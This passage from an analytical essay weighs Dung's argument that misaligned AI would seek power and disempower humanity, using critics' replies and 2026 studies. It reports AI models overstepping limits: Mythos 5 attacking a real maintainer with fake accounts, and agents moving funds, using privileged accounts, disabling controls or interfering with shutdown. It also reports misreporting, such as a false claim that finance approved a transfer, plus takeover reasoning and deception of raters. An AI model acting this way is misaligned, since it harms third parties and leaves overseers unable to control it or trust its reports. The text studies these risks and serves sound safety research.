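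A system's goal may also differ from its reward, a possibility that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss. That would weaken this evidence for orthogonality but strengthen the case for P3, because designers could choose the reward without choosing the goal.

P3 could still be true even if a superintelligence did become moral. If its designers were ruthless, it would refuse to do what they wanted and so be misaligned with them. The objection is therefore stronger against P4 than against P3.

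### Could alignment turn out to be easy?

Dung takes more seriously the hope that designers will learn alignment on weaker systems, where mistakes are survivable. An aligned AI might then help to align others, watch for dangerous projects, and defeat any misaligned rival. P3 would be false in that case even if someone built such a rival, because the rival wouldn't count as capable. For this to work, Dung says, four conditions must hold:

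- Aligning powerful AI is relatively easy.
- Methods developed on weaker AI carry over so well that nobody needs to practise on the dangerous kind.
- The first group to build AI capable of disempowering humanity is responsible and cares about alignment.
- One of the first such systems can stop others from building more of them, or can stop the ones they build.

Dung thinks it relatively unlikely that all four will hold. But the last two matter only if safety depends on a guardian. If a reliable method became cheap and made products better, even careless builders would want to use it. Dung replies that everyone would have to adopt the method and apply it correctly.

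In the forum exchange, Matthew Barnett was more optimistic because of how language models behave. He argued that models can learn human values from human data, so nobody needs to write down everything people care about. He said GPT-4 rarely misread its instructions, and stressed that it generally *did* what users intended rather than merely understanding them. Dung replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI would understand human values, but the question was whether designers could make it share them. He added that GPT-4 sometimes failed to do as asked, and that a more powerful system trained on human feedback might find that deceiving its raters earned more approval than following their instructions. Barnett answered that humans sometimes fail to follow instructions too. He said theorists had expected severe problems by the time AI could converse naturally, but engineers could patch the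 problems that actually arose.

Barnett also thought that each generation of AI could help align the next. A team of humans would first align a human-level AGI. He thought this was feasible because judging work is easier than producing it. That AGI would then help align a slightly better one, and so on. If the method approached its limits, the AI advisers of the time could warn people.

In a later paper, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Dung and the AI researcher Florian Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The technique closest to Barnett's proposal is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. It might fail if abilities jumped so far between generations that the older AI could no longer give useful feedback, if judging work weren't much easier than producing it, or if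 the systems colluded.

Dung and Mai mainly want to know whether different techniques would fail together. Ten independent safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time all fail at once only one time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the figure is one in ten. RLHF, a variant that uses feedback from AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation are all cheap, and they share five of the seven weaknesses:

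- very large or sudden gains in ability
- a tendency to deceive that appears early in training
- tasks that are about as hard to judge as to do
- bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training, for example on writing insecure code, to other areas
- dangerous generalisation from the alignment training itself

Some other techniques have fewer weaknesses but would put the companies using them at a greater disadvantage. "Scientist AI", for example, would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. For the foreseeable future it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, so competing companies have little reason to switch.

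Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. It identifies conditions in which a technique might fail but doesn't estimate how often it would, so it gives no probability for P3. Shared weaknesses make one builder's stack of safeguards less reliable. But if all 20 builders in the calculation use the same stack, they will tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance that none fails is higher than if their failures were independent.

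### Evidence from models in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the model's cyber safeguards, so it was able to reach outsiders, but this does not explain why it attacked them.

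In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models the researchers tested often attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

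These results support Dung against Barnett on one point, that a model can correctly say what it should do and then not do it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they did not test this explanation.

Barnett's account fits everyday use better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which its models got into real systems during security tests. A search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, found no others as serious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. But one misaligned system is enough to make P3 true, so the rarity of such cases is only limited reassurance.

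It is also unclear whether newer models behave better. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected a test of its alignment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

None of these models could disempower humanity, and designers may have much better methods by the time one can. But for now, even the most experienced companies can't reliably keep their models within the limits they set. In the four cases it examined, Anthropic found biased reasoning and a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. These faults are misalignment in Dung's sense, but they aren't evidence of a hidden final goal. A model with them would try to take over only if doing so seemed to help with its task.

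## Would such AI try to take control, and what would happen to people?

P4 rests on the claim that an AI with almost any unintended goal would have a reason to overthrow humanity, even though hardly any designer would make that its final goal.

### Power as a means

Dung starts from *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that some means are useful for many final goals in many situations. Survival is one, because an agent that no longer exists can't work towards anything. Power and resources are others. Bostrom's imagined paperclip maker could make more paperclips with more resources, and if it took control from humans, nobody could switch it off. It would have these reasons to take control even if it didn't hate anyone. Dung compares this to how humans treat gorillas. Nobody has the decline of gorilla populations as a final goal, but they declined because humans wanted space to live and entertainment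 for their children.

A useful means isn't always worth pursuing, so Dung adds a step. An AI that optimises for a final goal will pursue a means to it if three conditions hold:

- It believes that it can achieve the means.
- It believes that the means would help with the final goal.
- It expects the cost to be relatively low, measured by that same goal.

Dung thinks an AI able to disempower humanity would be smart enough to recognise that it could do so and that control would be useful. A takeover would use resources that the paperclip maker could have turned into paperclips, but Dung expects this loss to be small compared with the gain. He therefore thinks the AI would try as soon as it was sufficiently certain of winning.

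### Messy minds

One objection is that humans also find power useful, but most of them don't try to take over the world. Dung answers that no human is able to, and that some probably would if they could. He adds that those who wouldn't may care about other people, which makes them "aligned" with humanity, whereas P4 is only about misaligned AI.

He admits that this doesn't fully answer the objection. Human motivation is a mixture of partly competing drives, often with no clear line between final and instrumental goals, and any of these drives might keep someone from seeking power. Some people, for example, don't like being the centre of attention. A misaligned AI with similarly mixed motivations could also have no interest in ruling people.

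Dung replies that messiness would make an AI's goals unpredictable, which is no reason to expect them to be friendly. Only a small fraction of logically possible goals involve human wellbeing, and the attraction of power might outweigh the other drives. He also doubts that AI minds would be messy. He thinks that in standard reinforcement learning, the reward seems to determine the system's final goal, and anything else the system learns to seek is a means to that goal.

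Matthew Barnett called this "pretty confused" in the forum exchange. He argued that reinforcement learning selects systems for how well they get reward during training, rather than putting a goal into them, and that the result could be as messy as a human mind. Dung agreed that training needn't produce a clean separation of goals but thought it often does, citing systems that single-mindedly pursue a "stupid" goal because it earns reward. He granted that rewarding a single game score might produce a cleaner structure than rewarding many different things. This weakens his reply for language models, which developers reward for many kinds of work.

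Counting the logically possible goals doesn't help much either, because designers don't pick an AI's goals at random, and training on human data may make some goals much more likely than others.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that P4 needs much more than instrumental convergence as Dung defines it. He separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
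- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad cites Dung's definition as a statement of Goal Realization. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he does pursue it, in that he wants his monthly salary. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

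Dung's three conditions are meant to show that an AI would actually try to take control if control would be useful to it. Whether they do depends on what the AI counts as a downside. Dung mentions only the resources the AI would use up. An AI that cared about people, even imperfectly, would also count the harm to them.

Suppose that taking control would improve an AI's results by a net 40 units, and that the AI counts disempowering humanity as a loss of L units. If it is sure of succeeding, it will try when L is below 40. For the paperclip maker, L is zero, so it would try. The AI that slightly overvalues green tea is also misaligned, but its L might be in the thousands, and then it would leave humanity in control. Dung says in a footnote that his reasoning also seems to apply to more complex sets of misaligned goals, but the green-tea case shows that it doesn't apply to all of them.

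Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that are severe enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, so L is too small. In "rapid swamping", the AI values some other goal so much that achievable gains outweigh even a large L. Swamping is a serious possibility if the AI's goal has no upper limit, because the resources it could gain by taking over might be enormous. In that case, some concern for people would not be enough to protect them.

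Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that training will produce misalignment this severe. He discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys, but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. The agent was a very simple system, and he expects such errors to become rarer as AI learns from broader data. He also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused for the right moral reasons, but its answer is weak evidence of what a model would do. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, Mythos 5 usually said that its attack would be harmful but still carried it out.

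Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will tend to seek power. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which implies, roughly, that most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping options open. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down for good or enter a room where it can choose between two lasting states. Of the six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes, only two give shutdown the highest reward, so an agent with a randomly chosen assignment would usually avoid it.

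Thorstad objects that such counts don't show what goals a trained agent will have. He gives himself as an example. He could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most ways of shuffling the values he places on these outcomes would make him prefer a crime. It doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out harmless. The same objection applies to Dung's remark about logically possible goals.

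In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may not predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks the claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This helps Dung, since P4 is about AI that would win if it tried.

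### War or trade?

Barnett objected that Dung's argument would also apply to large countries, which are powerful and don't share all of one another's goals, but rarely try to conquer the world. He thought this was because war is risky and wasteful, so trade and compromise usually work better. He pointed out that simple economic models assume strangers have no goals in common and still don't generally predict war. On this view, even a thoroughly misaligned AI might prefer to make a deal.

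The philosopher Simon Goldstein sets out the model behind this reasoning in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). Two sides want shares of a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a proportion d of the pot and the winner takes the rest. If the AI's chance of winning is p, war is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humanity. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, each side can expect 0.4 from fighting. A deal is possible because war would destroy the remaining 0.2, so both sides would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 0.4.

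Wei Dai, another participant in the forum exchange, gave two reasons why the deal might fail. One was mistaken beliefs. If the AI thinks it has a 99 percent chance of winning and humans think they have a 50 percent chance, then with d = 0.2 the AI will demand at least 0.79 of the pot and humans at least 0.4, which adds up to more than 1. Dai expected such disagreements because nobody has experienced a war between humans and AI. Goldstein adds that tests of AI abilities don't translate into chances of victory, and that both sides would have reasons to bluff.

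Dai's other reason was the lack of credible commitments. Humans couldn't be sure that the AI would keep an agreement once it had become stronger. Goldstein calls this a power shift. In an invented example, a pot of 1 is available in each of ten periods, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. Humans have a 50 percent chance of winning now but only 10 percent from the second period on. If they fight now, they can expect 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4. If they wait, the AI can at best give them the whole first pot. After that, it can expect 0.72 per period from fighting, so it won't leave them more than 0.28. Waiting therefore gives humans at most 1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52. They do better to attack at once, and the AI may foresee this and strike first.

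An off-switch wouldn't easily solve the problem, because an AI that agreed to one would lose power. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the relationship between humans and AI as a game with two stable outcomes, one where neither side attacks and one where both do.

Barnett accepted that a war with AI was plausible, with a probability perhaps above 10 percent, but he didn't think it was the default outcome. He argued that humans mostly live in peace despite being irrational, so replacing one irrational side with a rational one shouldn't make war more likely.

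This argument may be of limited help against P4, because Goldstein restricts his model to AI with roughly human-level power. He says it doesn't apply to humans stepping on anthills, since the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power grows. P4 is about AI that is sure to win, so p = 1. With d = 0.2, humans have nothing to gain from fighting, and the AI would accept any deal that leaves them less than 0.2. The most humans can get falls towards zero as d does. An AI this powerful might still avoid a war, but it could largely dictate the terms of peace, and humans might permanently lose control of their future without any fighting.

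Dung did not find the comparison with human groups very persuasive. He found it plausible that a unified, goal-directed and sufficiently powerful agent would try to take control if it didn't care at all about the freedom and welfare of others. But he said the outcome "seems hard to predict" if the AI isn't fully misaligned, or if many AI systems fail to coordinate.

This concedes a lot, because his published premise covers any misaligned AI capable of the takeover, but here he was prepared to defend it only for AI that is completely indifferent to people. P4 can still be true if only one of the misaligned systems tries to take over, so it is more likely to be true in a world with many of them. But someone would have to build at least one system that is indifferent enough, or whose other goals outweigh its concern for people.

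### An experiment on instrumental behaviour

Dung later helped to test whether current AI agents break rules when it is useful to do so. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic office tasks in simulated computer systems. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt didn't mention:

- To make a financial audit pass, the agent could transfer funds into a restricted reserve.
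- To keep a cloud service within budget, it could take another team's credits.
- To submit a computing job on time, it could use an account with higher privileges.
- To finish a software rollout, it could override maintenance controls.
- To save a training run, it could disable the controls that were about to stop it.
- To finish an analysis, it could interfere with the planned shutdown of its machine.
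- To keep continuity between support shifts, it could hide notes for future sessions.

Each model attempted every task three times in each of eight variants, for a total of 1,680 runs. The researchers detected shortcuts mainly through automatic checks of the system's state, not from what the models said. They counted 86 cases, or 5.1 percent of runs. The table breaks these down, using counts calculated from the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

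| Variant | Cases in 210 runs | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut useful but forbidden, official route open | 4 | – |
| Monitoring | 6 | +1.0 |
| Vague rules | 14 | +4.8 |
| Critical stakes | 4 | 0.0 |
| Critical stakes with existential framing | 3 | −0.5 (from critical stakes) |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 | +6.2 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | −7.6 (from permitted and useful) |
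| Official route blocked | 37 | +15.7 |

The models took the shortcut most often when they couldn't complete the task without it. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. The total includes eighteen cases from the two variants that permitted the shortcut, so not every case broke a rule.

Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 66.3 percent of the cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. In one budget task, scaling down services still left the team 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, while GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, moved the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could reconcile the transfer later.

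An AI-assisted review of the 86 cases confirmed that 83 were shortcuts to complete the task. In 74 of these, the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document stating the relevant limits. Some models then misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, said finance had approved an unauthorised transfer. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

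In a follow-up on the three worst tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Three simple safeguards each cut this to 4 of 18: a reminder of the policy, a specific rule in the prompt, and an approved way to report the problem.

The number of cases fell from 17 to 1 when a permitted shortcut stopped being useful, which is some evidence that models respond to instrumental incentives, as Dung's conditions would predict. But the experiment doesn't show that models with many different final goals converge on seeking power, because the researchers assigned the goals and most of the shortcuts gave the models little power beyond the task. The results are also evidence against treating these models as strict optimisers, because they took no detected shortcut in 173 of the 210 runs where the official route was blocked, though in some of those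 runs they may have failed to find one or make it work.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a model's goals and that their results don't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. The tasks were short and had no live users or irreversible consequences. Three repetitions also leave a lot of uncertainty, and models may have suspected a test without saying so. The experiment therefore supports a modest form of Goal Pursuit in some models, but it provides almost no evidence for or against Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

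### Extinction or a comfortable life without power?

Dung thinks the most likely result of an AI takeover would be human extinction. An AI pursuing a misaligned goal would seek as many resources as possible, including those people need to live, such as space. Killing everyone would also be a simple and effective way to stop people from interfering. He finds it hard to see why an AI that no longer depended on human labour would keep disempowered humans alive.

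Barnett objected that "disempowerment" covers very different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1 percent of the world's income but live well, and AI generally treats them well. In another, they live in permanent poverty and oppression. Barnett thought the first was acceptable and more or less the default outcome. He accused Dung of predicting disempowerment in this broad sense and then implying that every form of it is bad.

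Dung agreed that he could have explained the term more clearly, but said he mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction. He considered both of Barnett's futures significant, despite important ethical differences between them. He added that the ambiguity matters only for P4, because anyone who expects AI to compromise with humans should think the comfortable future much more likely than the oppressive one. This answer makes P4 harder to defend. The paper's comparison with chimpanzees also covers comfortable lives in which humans have no say, but if only oppression and extinction count, Dung has to show that AI would do more than take most of the power.

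The philosopher Adam Bales offers more precise terms in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. *Domination* means AI has illegitimate power over people, and Bales concentrates on cases where it uses that power. *Incapacitation* means people lose the ability to build flourishing lives. *Disenfranchisement* means humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. If AI controlled the rest of the Milky Way but left humans most of Earth's resources, humanity would be largely disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Barnett's comfortable future might be similar.

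Bales also distinguishes power *to* do things from power *over* others. Instrumental convergence is about the first kind, which one agent can gain without taking it from anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets richer while other people get healthier. Human disempowerment follows only if AI would also gain its power at people's expense or use it against them.

An AI might seek power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this applies only in a "Goldilocks zone", where AI is strong enough to control humans but still has something to gain or fear from them. A far more powerful AI would have little reason to control people, which weakens Dung's argument that it would kill them to prevent interference.

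Dung's point about resources doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone, because an AI could take what people need even if they were no threat and no use to it. Bales thinks this is most likely if the AI has "broadly-scoped" goals, which cover long periods and large scales and can never be fully satisfied. An AI that only has to advise on a stock trade within the next minute would need few resources. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop broad goals, and he guesses that they won't seek power insatiably. Even an insatiable AI might leave people enough to live on if they could retaliate with sufficiently destructive weapons, but an AI facing that threat might not be able to disempower humanity in Dung's sense.
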